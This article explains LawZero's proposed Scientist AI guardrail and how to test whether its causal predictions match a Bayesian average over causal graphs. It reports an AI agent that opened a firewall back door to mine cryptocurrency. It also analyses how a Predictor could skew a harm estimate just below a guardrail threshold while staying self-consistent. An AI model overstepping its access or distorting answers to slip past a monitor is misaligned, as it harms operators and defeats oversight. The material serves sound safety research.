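# Telling Sampling Error from Goal-Directed Distortion in an AI's Causal Predictions

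## The Scientist AI and its averages over causal graphs

The Scientist AI is a proposed AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads its development at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) set out the idea, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) developed it into a formal safety case. No complete version exists yet, but LawZero is building and testing the parts step by step (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, *The Scientist AI*, 2026).

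People would often want the Scientist AI to predict the results of actions, such as a doctor giving a drug or an operator running a program. The available data usually fit more than one account of what causes what, so the Scientist AI should average the predictions of those accounts, weighting each account by its probability. A trained network's answer will sometimes differ from that average, either through ordinary error or because the network has a goal nobody intended.

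### What the system is for

LawZero worries about how current AI systems learn. They first imitate human text, much of it written by people pursuing goals, and then receive rewards for answers that people approve of. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* calls one possible result "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. One of its examples is an AI agent at Alibaba that, according to the company's own researchers, opened a back door in the firewall and diverted company processors to mine cryptocurrency.

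The 2025 proposal lists three uses for an AI without such drives. It could speed up scientific research, help researchers build more capable AI safely, or serve as a guardrail on another AI system. When the other system proposes an action, the Scientist AI considers the plausible readings of a safety rule and estimates the probability that the action would violate at least one of them. If the probability is above a threshold, the guardrail blocks the action. The guardrail is also the use closest to a product. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes LawZero's immediate aim as a tool that attaches to existing commercial models.

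The Scientist AI's Predictor is a neural network that takes a question and its context and returns a probability. Its Explainer proposes statements that might bear on the question, such as unobserved causes, and can add a diagram of how they connect. The Predictor, not the Explainer, assigns the probability that each statement is true.

The system can therefore answer a question in two ways. The Predictor can return a probability directly, as a quick intuition, or the system can draw several sets of explanatory statements, work out the answer under each and take the mean. Bengio and colleagues expect the slower method to help with hard questions, much as a proof sketch can give more confidence in a theorem than a first impression does. It isn't an independent check, however, because the same Predictor evaluates the statements. Fornasiere and colleagues call the Predictor the estimator and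 the part that proposes explanations the generator. They accept that the generator may sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments, on the grounds that a neutral estimator will judge them, so the design depends mostly on the Predictor.

Most text enters the training data as a record that somebody made a claim, so "the Earth is flat" becomes "this website stated that the Earth is flat". The Predictor then has to estimate separately, from all the evidence, whether the claim is true.

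### Seeing and setting

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly causes. In the usual version, the arrows never form a loop. Each variable has a mechanism, which is the rule that determines its value from its direct causes and some random noise.

Take a town that adds a chemical to its water in some weeks. Suppose that it has records for 150 weeks. It used the chemical in 50 of them, and illness was high in 40 of those 50. Of the other 100 weeks, only 20 had high illness. Weeks with the chemical plainly show more illness, and at least three causal graphs could explain why:

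- **Graph 1:** the chemical causes illness.
- **Graph 2:** reports of illness prompt the town to use the chemical.
- **Graph 3:** hot weather causes both. It makes people ill, and it leads the town to treat the water.

Someone who learns only that a past week had the chemical should put the probability of high illness at 40 in 50, or 0.8, whichever graph is right. Seeing that the chemical was present is different from deciding to add it next week, regardless of the weather or the illness reports. The standard notation for such an action is the do-operator. P(y | x) is the probability of y after seeing x, and P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if an outside action sets x.

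We calculate the second quantity from a graph by deleting every arrow that points into the chemical, fixing the chemical at "added" and leaving the other mechanisms unchanged. Graph 1 has no arrows into the chemical, so observing that it was added and setting it to "added" give the same probability of illness, 0.8. In graph 2, the deletion removes the only link between the two variables, so illness stays at its general rate of 60 weeks in 150, or 0.4. Graph 3 also gives 0.4, because heat still causes illness as before and the chemical has no effect on illness.

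More records of the same kind may never settle which graph is right, because observation alone generally can't distinguish "A causes B" from "B causes A" when A and B are correlated (Jain, Deleu and colleagues, *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, 2023). Graph 3 is easier to test if the town also recorded temperatures, since it implies that the chemical and illness are unrelated among equally hot weeks. Adding the chemical in randomly chosen weeks would separate graph 1 from the other two, but a guardrail has to return an answer before anyone runs that experiment.

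### The average over graphs

Under Bayes' rule, the posterior probability P(G | D) of a graph G given data D is proportional to the prior P(G) times P(D | G). The prior is the graph's plausibility before considering the data, and P(D | G) measures how well the graph fits the data, averaged over the mechanisms it might have. The Scientist AI's prior favours short theories, and each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its prior probability.

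Suppose the posterior for the town is 0.5 for graph 1, 0.3 for graph 2 and 0.2 for graph 3. If graphs 1 and 2 fit the records equally well, the difference between 0.5 and 0.3 comes entirely from the prior, perhaps from what engineers know about how waterworks decide on treatment. *Use What You Know* (2026) mentions that assumptions about the mechanisms can also shift the posterior towards some graphs.

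The correct answer about an action follows from these weights:

P(y | do(x), D) = sum over G of P(G | D) × P(y | do(x), G, D)

This is the ordinary rule for averaging over possibilities, with one extra step. The general rule would weight each graph by its probability given both the data and the action, but an action imposed from outside is not evidence about what causes what, so the weights stay at P(G | D). *Estimating Interventional Distributions with Uncertain Causal Graphs through Meta-Learning* (Dhir, Diaconu et al., 2025) gives the same formula with a second average inside it, over the mechanisms that each graph allows.

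A system has mixture coherence when its direct answer to the left-hand side agrees with the weighted sum on the right. For the town, the sum is:

| Graph | Posterior probability | Probability of illness under do(chemical) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: chemical causes illness | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| 2: illness prompts use of the chemical | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| 3: hot weather causes both | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
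| **Total** | **1.0** | | **0.60** |

Suppose an AI system running the waterworks proposes to add the chemical, and a guardrail blocks any action whose probability of harm is 0.5 or more. The guardrail blocks the proposal at 0.60, but lets the system add the chemical if the Predictor returns 0.48.

A flat threshold of 0.5 simplifies the actual design. In the version Bengio and colleagues describe, the system withholds an output if releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of harm by a set amount or more. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1-p), where p is the probability of harm.

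Averaging avoids relying on a single explanation. A system that used only the most probable graph would return 0.8 for the town, and one that used only one of the others would return 0.4. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that ordinary training methods encourage this reliance, because a network can fit the data equally well by assigning all the probability to one explanation. If the action is harmless under that explanation, a guardrail will approve the action with misplaced confidence.

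### Why a network has to approximate

Summing over three graphs takes a minute by hand. But three variables already allow 25 loop-free graphs, five allow 29,281, and ten allow more than a billion billion. Each graph also requires an average over mechanisms, which can be solved exactly only in simple cases. Any practical system therefore has to approximate these averages.

One approach is to draw a manageable number of graphs in proportion to their posterior probability and average their answers. Older samplers move from graph to graph by small random changes, and they can take exponentially long to move between separate clusters of graphs that explain the data well. Jain and colleagues favour a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which builds each graph one arrow at a time and learns to produce finished graphs in proportion to their prior probability times their fit to the data. Its estimates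 of each arrow's probability came close to the exact values on small problems, the only ones where the exact posterior could be computed for comparison.

The other approach is to train a network to return the average directly. In the version Jain and colleagues describe, training repeatedly draws a graph from the posterior and penalises the network by the squared difference between its output and that graph's answer. For the town, the target is 0.8 half the time and 0.4 half the time. The expected penalty for an output g is 0.04 + (g - 0.60)², which is smallest at 0.60. An output of 0.48 raises the penalty from 0.04 to 0.0544. Training therefore pushes the output towards the correct average, but the push is weak for an error large enough to reverse the guardrail's decision.

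Dhir and colleagues train a network to predict the outcomes of interventions without sampling graphs from the posterior. They generate artificial worlds by drawing a graph and its mechanisms from the prior, produce a table of observations from each world, then intervene in it and record the outcome. The network receives only the observations and the intervention, and is trained to predict the outcome. With unlimited examples and capacity, the best possible network returns exactly the graph-averaged answer. In experiments where they could calculate that answer, their network converged to it. They assume that the data include every common cause, so the town's records would have to include temperature.

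Researchers are actively developing this approach. *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026) describes several related networks, some that receive no information about the graph and others that accept partial knowledge of it. *CAFE* (2026) extends the approach to predicting what would have happened to a particular individual under a different treatment. The network in *A Causal Foundation Model for Structure and Outcome Prediction* (2026) predicts both arrows and outcomes, so one model supplies material for both sides of the mixture formula. All of these networks work on datasets with a fixed set of variables, whereas the Predictor would have to work with statements in ordinary language, where nobody can list the graphs. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had tried methods for sampling causal theories only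 on short, specialised theories and had not yet shown that the methods scale.

### Honest answers and wrong answers

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if the prior, the class of models under consideration and the data determine its answers, and no preference about the effects of those answers influences them. An honest Predictor can still be wrong. If Graph 2 is the true graph for the town, the chemical is harmless and the probability of illness is 0.4, but the honest answer is still 0.60 because the prior and the records support it.

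An honest network may also miss 0.60 itself, because limited computing power restricts how closely it can approximate the posterior. The 2025 proposal calls this "computational uncertainty" and distinguishes it from uncertainty due to limited data, since more computation reduces it even when the data stay the same.

LawZero hopes to make the AI honest through consequence invariance, which means that neither training nor the AI's answers favour one future over another that the prior treats as equivalent. The 2026 paper also proves, under stated conditions, a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The bound covers hidden goals, but LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that the safety case does not cover one-off honest mistakes. A guardrail that approves a harmful action by mistake is still a problem for the town, but it needs a different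 remedy from one that does so on purpose.

A network could return 0.48 for several reasons. In this example, every answer between 0.4 and 0.8 corresponds to some weight on graph 1, and 0.48 corresponds to a weight of 0.2 instead of the correct 0.5. Chance alone could produce this error. If the system averages over ten sampled graphs and only two are graph 1, the result is exactly 0.48, and a fair sampler will draw graph 1 two times or fewer in about one of every eighteen sets of ten. A sampler that had learned to visit graph 1 too rarely would produce low answers repeatedly. The weights might also be right and the error lie inside graph 1, where the network might put the probability of illness at 0.56 instead of 0.8. Or the network might return 0.48 because the guardrail allows the chemical at that number.

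## Measuring the gap between a direct answer and the average over graphs

A tester can check an answer such as 0.48 by asking the network for every number in the mixture formula and then doing the sum separately. For the town, this takes seven questions:

1. One question asks for the direct answer: how probable is high illness if the town adds the chemical next week, regardless of the weather and the illness reports?
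2. Three questions ask how probable each graph is.
3. Three questions ask for the answer under each graph. For graph 1, the tester might write: "Suppose a completely reliable check has shown that the chemical causes illness. How probable is high illness if the town adds it next week?"

Each question goes to the network in a fresh session, so that no answer can influence another. The tester then works out the weighted average. The residual is the direct answer minus this average, with both in log-odds:

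residual = ln(p/(1 - p)) - ln(q/(1 - q))

Here p is the direct answer and q is the average. With p = 0.48 and q = 0.60, the residual is -0.08 - 0.41, or about -0.49. The minus sign means the direct answer is lower than the average.

On the log-odds scale, a change from 1% to 2% is about as large as a change from 33% to 50%. This suits a guardrail, because understating a 2% risk of disaster as 1% can matter a great deal, even though the difference is only one percentage point. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Answers of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite log-odds, so the tester has to cap them, for example at 0.01 and 0.99.

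Careless questions can produce a residual by themselves. The questions about the graphs shouldn't mention the plan to add the chemical, because the network might treat the plan as evidence that illness reports have come in and put more weight on graph 2. The three graph probabilities also have to sum to 1. If the network gave 0.45, 0.27 and 0.18, the average would come to 0.54, and a correct direct answer of 0.60 would appear too high by about 0.25 in log-odds. Dividing each probability by their total, 0.9, brings the average back to 0.60.

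### The network's own average and the exact one

The seven questions test whether the network's answers are consistent with each other. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer, or even which graphs the data favour. A stricter test compares the direct answer with the exact average, using graph probabilities and per-graph answers calculated from Bayes' rule. The two tests can give different results. The table shows three networks that all give the correct answers under each graph (0.8, 0.4 and 0.4) but differ in their direct answer or their stated weight for graph 1.

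| Direct answer | Stated weight on graph 1 | Network's own average | Residual against its own average | Residual against the exact average, 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.5 | 0.60 | -0.49 | -0.49 |
| 0.48 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0 | -0.49 |
| 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.48 | +0.49 | 0 |

The network in the second row is perfectly consistent, yet a guardrail that relied on it would let the chemical through. The network in the third row leads the guardrail to the right decision but outputs the wrong weight. A network that learned the exact posterior would have a residual of zero in both columns. A non-zero residual therefore proves that at least one of the seven answers differs from the posterior, but a zero in the fourth column doesn't prove that they are all correct.

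The exact average can be computed only for small problems. Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, had to list every graph on five variables to check a GFlowNet against the exact posterior. *Computing Posterior Probabilities of Structural Features in Bayesian Networks* (2012) says that summing over all graphs is practical only for fewer than eight variables. Its method reuses partial sums to reach 20 variables, but it returns the probability of particular arrows or groups of arrows, not a list of whole graphs with their weights. According to *Towards Scalable Bayesian Learning of Causal DAGs* (2020), algorithms with proven accuracy could handle only up to around 25 variables.

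Beyond that size, the tester has to estimate the average from a sample of graphs, which adds its own error. In the town, the answers under randomly drawn graphs have a standard deviation of 0.2, so an average over ten independent draws has a standard error of about 0.06, or 0.26 in log-odds. A residual of -0.49 is then less than two standard errors from zero, which is weak evidence of a real gap. With 100 draws, the standard error falls to about 0.08 in log-odds, and the same residual is hard to attribute to chance. These calculations require independent draws. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) explains that a GFlowNet produces them, whereas in the older samplers each graph depends on the one before, so 100 draws contain less information than 100 independent ones.

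### Potash's test of seven language models

Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor's quick answers to be "potentially incoherent", which is one reason they add the slower method. Nobody can yet measure this incoherence on a finished Scientist AI, but *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) measured it on seven current language models not specially trained for consistency.

The test uses the law of total probability. If z stands for the possible states of something unknown, the probability of X should equal the sum over z of P(z) × P(X | z). Mixture coherence is the same rule with causal graphs as the unknown. In most of Potash's questions, the unknown was something simpler that the model had to infer from records in the prompt. There were four families of items:

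- In the source items, several news sources report on a claim, and each has a track record. The unknown is whether one source is careful or careless.
- In the diagnostic items, an inspection log describes a faulty machine, and the unknown is which of three faults it has.
- The HoVer items come from an existing dataset of claims that combine several facts. Potash replaced the real names with invented ones so that models couldn't answer from memory. The unknown is whether one of the facts is true, or whether a source is careful.
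- In the causal items, a table of counts covers a treatment, an outcome and a third variable that affects both. The question is what would happen if somebody imposed the treatment.

One source item asks whether a textile plant will close. The correct probability that a certain newspaper is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability of closure is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 0.307. Every item has an exact answer, which let Potash measure accuracy separately from consistency. The source, diagnostic and HoVer items also had a version with phrases such as "usually" in place of the numbers.

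Every model answered the same 1,590 prompts, covering 95 items. For 60 items, Potash asked each question in three wordings: "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". The repeats can separate a model whose answers are unsteady from one whose answers conflict in every wording.

### Noise, lean and spread

Let r(i,k) be the residual for comparison i in wording k. Potash treats it as a stable part plus noise:

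r(i,k) = μ(i) + e(i,k)

The size of the rewording noise comes from how much the three residuals for the same comparison differ:

noise² = average over i of the variance of r(i,1), r(i,2) and r(i,3)

Averaging the three residuals gives an estimate of μ(i), but a third of the noise variance remains in that average and has to come off:

persistent² = average over i of (mean of r(i,1), r(i,2) and r(i,3))² - noise²/3

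The persistent part then splits in two:

persistent² = lean² + spread²

The lean is the signed average of μ(i) across comparisons, and the spread is the standard deviation of μ(i) across them. Suppose the town's question gives residuals of -0.60, -0.49 and -0.38 in the three wordings. The noise is then 0.11 and the stable part is about -0.49. If a second question has a stable part of +0.49, the lean over the two questions is zero and the spread is about 0.49. If the second question's stable part is also -0.49, the lean is -0.49 and the spread is zero.

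The results are below, in log-odds. An asterisk marks a persistent part whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

| Model | Average size of residual | Rewording noise | Persistent part | Spread | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08* | 0.08 | -0.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27* | 0.26 | +0.08 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.20 | +0.05 |
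| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28* | 0.26 | -0.11 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.09 | -0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35* | 0.32 | +0.14 |

The first column of numbers averages over 90 items in a single wording and leaves out the causal items. The other columns use the 83 comparisons that Potash repeated and weight large residuals more heavily. DeepSeek's persistent part is larger than its average residual because DeepSeek was almost exactly consistent on most items and far off on a few.

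For GPT and Opus, the average gap was less than two percentage points. Gemini and GLM had the same average residual, but apparently for different reasons. Much of GLM's inconsistency varied with the wording, so averaging several answers should reduce it. Gemini's residuals were consistently nonzero on particular items, so asking again wouldn't help.

The leans were small, and Haiku's and DeepSeek's direct answers tended to be higher than their averages, while Gemini's tended to be lower. Potash concludes that no fixed correction would repair the answers, because most of the persistent part of the gap varies from item to item. Potash also takes the lack of a common direction as a sign that the failures come from each model's training, not from a shared shortcut. The second conclusion is more tentative, since the 83 comparisons come from only 57 items.

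Consistency was nearly perfect when the prompt gave every number and the question was a plain calculation. The largest residuals came from the verbal version of the HoVer items, where Gemini averaged 0.64 and Haiku 0.80. The same two models averaged only about 0.1 on the verbal diagnostic items, so difficulty with vague words can't fully explain the HoVer residuals. The HoVer items also require the model to judge several linked facts together. When one wording of a question drew more reasoning from a model than another, the residual was no smaller on average.

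### Large residuals and wrong answers

Within every model, larger residuals went with larger errors in the direct answer. The rank correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.62, and answers with a residual above 0.5 had two to five times the error of answers with a residual of 0.1 or less. Part of this is arithmetic, because if the direct answer and the average are far apart, they can't both be close to the truth. The residual is still useful, because a tester can calculate it when nobody knows the right answer and treat a large one as a warning.

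The residual doesn't show whether the direct answer or the average over graphs is more accurate. When the two were far apart, the average was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini and 28% for Haiku. Most of DeepSeek's error came from the probabilities it gave to the unknown itself. Over all the items, the average beat the direct answer less than half the time for every model. This is a reason for caution about the Scientist AI, whose slower method relies on the same kind of averaging, although its training is supposed to make the estimates it averages more reliable than an ordinary language model's.

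### The causal items

Only five of the 95 shared items were causal. In a typical one, a laboratory has records of 500 batteries from an older and a newer production line. Technicians chose slow charging mostly for the newer batteries, which last longer anyway. Among the slow-charged batteries, 59.8% kept their capacity, but if the laboratory charged every battery slowly, the figure would be 52.6%. To get 52.6%, a model has to calculate the rate among slow-charged batteries from each production line, then weight the two rates by each line's share of all 500 batteries.

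The models' direct answers matched their averages over graphs almost perfectly. The average residual was at most 0.002 for five models, 0.030 for DeepSeek and 0.047 for GLM. The two larger residuals each come from one wrong answer to the same item. DeepSeek gave 0.6735 where its own pieces implied 0.605, and GLM gave 0.375 where its pieces implied 0.275. Each wrong answer matches, to the last digit given, the rate among batteries that had received the treatment, but the item asked what the rate would be if the treatment were set by intervention.

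However, these results provide little evidence about mixture coherence, because the models already knew the causal graph. The prompt stated that the production line was the only thing affecting both the charging method and the outcome. The average was over production lines within that graph, so no model had to weigh one graph against another. In the town example, the equivalent would be to tell the network that graph 3 is correct and ask it to average over hot and cool weeks.

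### Tests with uncertain graphs

Researchers have compared direct answers with an average over uncertain graphs, but only in very small cases. The network of Dhir and colleagues converged to the exact average on problems with two variables, simple linear mechanisms and three possible graphs: the first variable causes the second, the second causes the first, or neither causes the other. It converged even in a version where the data could never reveal the causal direction. In that version, its answer stayed some way from the answer under the true graph, as a correct average should.

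Their experiment compares the network's direct answer with the average over graphs under the exact posterior. The network does not output probabilities for graphs, so nobody could compare its answer with an average weighted by its own probabilities. Their distance measure is also never negative, so it gives how far the answer is from the average but not whether it is too high or too low.

The network in *Use What You Know* can answer with or without information about the graph, so it supplies both the direct answer and the answer for each graph, but it doesn't output the weights on the graphs. In one example with two variables, the data fit both directions equally well, and the example's design sets the weight of each direction at one half. The network returned an even mixture of the two directions' answers when it wasn't given the direction, and the answer for that direction alone when it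 was. This is mixture coherence with an uncertain graph, but the paper shows it only in a plot of this example and doesn't report a residual.

*A Causal Foundation Model for Structure and Outcome Prediction* comes closest to having all three ingredients, because its network also gives a probability for every arrow. Arrow probabilities aren't enough to reconstruct the graph probabilities, though. In the town, the arrow from chemical to illness has probability 0.5 and the reverse arrow has 0.3. Drawing the two arrows independently would put both in 15% of the sampled graphs, although none of the town's three possible graphs contains both. The paper reports a related problem with predicting whether one variable affects another by any route. The network's direct prediction was much more accurate than a prediction from graphs that the researchers sampled using its arrow probabilities. A residual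 calculated from such graphs would partly measure the error introduced by this crude sampling.

No published study appears to have collected and compared one network's direct answer, its probability for each whole graph and its answer under each graph. For three variables, the full test would take 51 questions per item, two for each of the 25 graphs and one for the direct answer. For five variables it would take 58,563 questions, so a tester would have to sample graphs instead.

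### Why a residual doesn't identify its cause

Suppose testing the town's network gave a residual of -0.49 in every wording. The network's answers would conflict, but the residual would be the same whether training on small samples of graphs had lowered the direct answer or the network was lowering it to stay below the guardrail's threshold.

Sometimes the exact value reveals the cause. The battery answers matched the observed rates to several digits, which made the mistake easy to recognise. The same mistake in the town would give 0.8 and a residual of +0.98, so it can't explain the residual of -0.49. A goal of getting the chemical approved doesn't imply any particular value, since any answer below 0.5 would be enough.

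Splitting the gap into lean and spread doesn't establish whether a goal distorted the answers either. An ordinary bias can produce a lean, and a goal that affects only a few questions can produce almost none. If a network shifted its answers by -0.49 on 10 questions out of 1,000 and was perfectly consistent on the rest, the lean would be about -0.005 and the spread about 0.05. That spread is smaller than GPT-6.1 Sol's, and both leans are close to zero. A network that changed its stated graph weights to match its distorted answers would show no gap between those answers and its own average.

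## Systematic errors that need no goal

Sampling noise alone can make an honest system wrong. With K independently drawn graphs, the town's average has a standard error of 0.2/√K, which is 0.04 for 25 graphs and 0.02 for 100. The estimates fall on both sides of 0.60.

Even without a goal, approximation can bias answers in the same direction every time, and the bias can depend on how rare or harmful the outcome is. An error in a constant direction is therefore not enough to show that something other than approximation, such as a goal, caused it.

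Even fair sampling can produce a systematic error when a danger depends on one improbable graph. Suppose that graph has a posterior probability of 0.01 and puts the probability of disaster at 0.9, while every other graph puts it at 0.001. The exact average is about 0.01. A set of 25 draws has a 78% chance of missing the dangerous graph, which gives an estimate of 0.001. Sets that include the graph give about 0.037 or more, so the estimates are right on average. But their log-odds average about 1.5 below the exact value. A tester who compared correct direct answers with such estimates over many similar questions would therefore find a lean of about +1.5 in log-odds. With 1,000 draws, the chance of missing the graph falls to about 1 in 23,000.

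### Judgments pulled towards one half

People tend to overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones. Many psychologists took biases like these as evidence that people use rules of thumb instead of probability theory. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, proposed a simpler account called "probability theory plus noise". In the usual form of the model, a person judges how common an event is by counting remembered instances, but misreads each instance with some probability d. An event with true probability p then gets an average estimate of:

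(1 - d) × p + d × (1 - p) = p + d × (1 - 2p)

The last term is positive when p is below 0.5 and negative when p is above it, so random noise still biases the average estimate. For example, if an event never happens, misreading can only add instances of it, so the average estimate is d instead of 0.

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, explain the same pull as a sensible response to small samples. Someone who imagines ten cases of an event with probability 0.05 will see no occurrences 60% of the time, and the plain frequency would then be 0. The Bayesian Sampler model combines the sample with a general-purpose prior, which works like 2b extra cases, half of them with the event and half without. With N real samples, the average judgment is:

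(Np + b)/(N + 2b)

For N = 10 and b = 1, an impossible event gets an average estimate of 1/12, or 0.083, and a certain one gets 0.917. The noise model gives the same averages if d is 1/12, so average judgments of this kind can't distinguish the two models. If true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the prior would reduce the average squared error of individual estimates from 0.0167 to 0.0139. With the prior, though, the estimates are no longer fully consistent with one another.

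Both models predict which rules of probability the judgments will break. Suppose that next week has a 0.5 probability of hot weather, 0.4 of high illness and 0.3 of both, so the probability of at least one is 0.6. Two identities should hold:

- P(hot) + P(ill) - P(both) - P(at least one) = 0
- P(hot) + P(ill but not hot) - P(at least one) = 0

With N = 10 and b = 1, the average judgments in the first identity give 0.500 + 0.417 - 0.333 - 0.583 = 0. The model multiplies each probability by 10/12 and adds 0.083, and the additions cancel because two terms are positive and two are negative. The other identity has two positive terms and one negative, so one addition is left over and the total is 0.500 + 0.167 - 0.583 = 0.083. An identity with two more positive terms than negative ones would give 0.167. In data from two experiments, Costello and Watts found that people's judgments were very close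 to what probability theory requires where the model predicts that the noise will cancel.

The mixture formula multiplies judgments, so the pull doesn't cancel exactly. The table applies N = 10 and b = 1 to all seven of the town network's answers.

| Quantity | Exact | With the pull |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.60 | 0.583 |
| Weight of graph 1 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| Weight of graph 2 | 0.30 | 0.333 |
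| Weight of graph 3 | 0.20 | 0.250 |
| Answer under graph 1 | 0.80 | 0.750 |
| Answer under graph 2 or 3 | 0.40 | 0.417 |
| Average over graphs | 0.60 | 0.618 |
| Average with weights rescaled to sum to 1 | 0.60 | 0.571 |

The residual is about -0.145 with the network's stated weights, and +0.053 after rescaling. Whether the tester rescales the weights therefore changes the sign of the residual, even without goal-directed distortion.

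More graphs make the problem worse. Three variables allow 25 graphs, and if the network estimated each one's weight separately with the same pull, the stated weights would sum to 2.92. After rescaling, 71% of the total weight would be spread evenly over the 25 graphs regardless of the data, and a graph whose correct weight was 0.5 would get 0.17.

The pull also raises estimates of rare harms. A harm with probability 0.01 gets an average estimate of 0.092, while one with probability 0.99 gets 0.908. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* uses the model to explain overestimates of small probabilities and underestimates of large ones in its own data. Since most severe harms are rare, a tester with access to the exact values would see the network repeatedly overestimate danger and might suspect a preference for caution, but the network would overestimate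 a rare benefit just as much. A tester without the exact values might not notice the error. If every graph gave the harm a probability of 0.01, the direct answer and the rescaled average would both be 0.092, and the residual would be zero.

Limited sampling can also make honest answers depend on wording. *The samplr package*, a paper on software for modelling human judgment, describes the finding that people give lower probabilities when a question includes unlikely examples than when it includes likely ones. A search that starts from the examples and stops early would have this effect. If the Predictor searched in a similar way, it might give a lower probability for "illness, such as a rare poisoning" than for "illness, such as an upset stomach", even if both questions covered every illness.

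### The same pattern in older language models

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, looked for these patterns in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of LLaMA 2. They used 24 pairs of events, half about English weather and half about politics and society. They asked the models separately for the probabilities of single events, combinations ("X and Y") and alternatives ("X or Y"), then put the answers into eight probability identities.

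As in humans, the deviations grew with the imbalance between positive and negative terms. The larger models deviated less on average, but none was perfectly coherent. When Zhu and Griffiths repeated a question five times, the answers varied most near the middle of the scale and least near 0 and 1. The Bayesian Sampler predicts this too, because it gives a judgment a variance of Np(1 - p)/(N + 2b)².

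The results fit both models of human judgment. Zhu and Griffiths prefer the Bayesian Sampler, mainly because other researchers have argued that predicting the next word involves implicit Bayesian inference. The identities are also a crude test, since a model that answered 0.5 to every question would break them in the same proportions. These language models are now several generations old, and the current ones that Potash tested showed no shared bias.

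### How a learned sampler builds a graph

The Bayesian Sampler assumes that the samples are fair. A network that must learn to sample causal graphs may favour some graphs over others, and averaging more of its samples won't correct that bias.

*Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* introduced DAG-GFlowNet, a GFlowNet that starts from a graph with no arrows. At each step, a neural network gives a probability of stopping and a probability for each arrow it could add next. The program rules out arrows that would create a loop. When the process stops, the current graph is the sample.

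Each graph G has a score R(G), equal to its prior probability times its fit to the data. The score is proportional to the posterior probability. During training, the program takes pairs of graphs, G and G', where G' has one extra arrow, and adjusts the network to bring the two sides of this equation together:

R(G') × B × P(stop | G) = R(G) × P(add the arrow | G) × P(stop | G')

B is 1 divided by the number of arrows in G'. This accounts for the different orders in which the sampler could have added the same arrows.

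In an example with two variables, X and Y, the graph with no arrow scores 2, the graph with an arrow from X to Y scores 5, and the graph with the reverse arrow scores 3. A correct sampler stops immediately with probability 0.2, adds the X-to-Y arrow with probability 0.5, and adds the reverse arrow with probability 0.3. After adding either arrow, it has to stop, because another arrow would create a loop. For the X-to-Y arrow, the left side of the equation is 5 × 1 × 0.2 and the right side is 2 × 0.5 × 1, so both equal 1. If the equation holds for every pair of graphs that differ by one arrow, the sampler draws each graph in proportion to its score, and nobody has to add up the scores of all possible graphs.

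A real network satisfies the equation only roughly, and its errors can be systematic. Tristan Deleu, who led the work on DAG-GFlowNet, reports in *Generative Flow Networks* that training could drive the probability of stopping towards zero for almost every graph. Both sides of the equation are then close to zero, whatever the scores, and the sampler keeps adding arrows until no more will fit. Deleu prevented this by computing one of the two stopping probabilities with an older copy of the network that was updated only occasionally. Without the fix, the sampler would consistently add too many arrows, and so predict effects from actions that have none, even though it has no goal of distorting the predictions.

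### How closely the samplers match the exact posterior

For graphs with up to five variables, Deleu trained samplers in several ways and compared their distributions with the exact posterior. The comparison used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions that don't overlap. In the table, "one-arrow" training uses the equation above, and "whole-path" training uses a related equation for the whole route from the empty graph to the finished one. "Reverse KL" is a standard objective from an older family of methods. Training with exploration includes some random moves, so the network also learns from graphs it would rarely build by itself.

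| Training method | 3 variables | 4 variables | 5 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-arrow, with exploration | 0.000005 | 0.00002 | 0.0005 |
| Whole-path, with exploration | 0.0000004 | 0.000009 | 0.0005 |
| Whole-path, no exploration | 0.022 | 0.123 | 0.277 |
| Reverse KL, no exploration | 0.022 | 0.125 | 0.306 |
| Reverse KL, with exploration | 0.014 | 0.605 | 0.656 |

The best results have a divergence of 0.0005, which means that at most about 3% of the total probability is on the wrong graphs. In the town, where the graphs' answers differ by at most 0.4, that could move the average by no more than about 0.013. The same divergence is less reassuring for a rare disaster. If the danger depends on one graph with a posterior probability of 0.01, a sampler with this divergence could give that graph only half its proper weight, which would cut the estimated risk almost in half.

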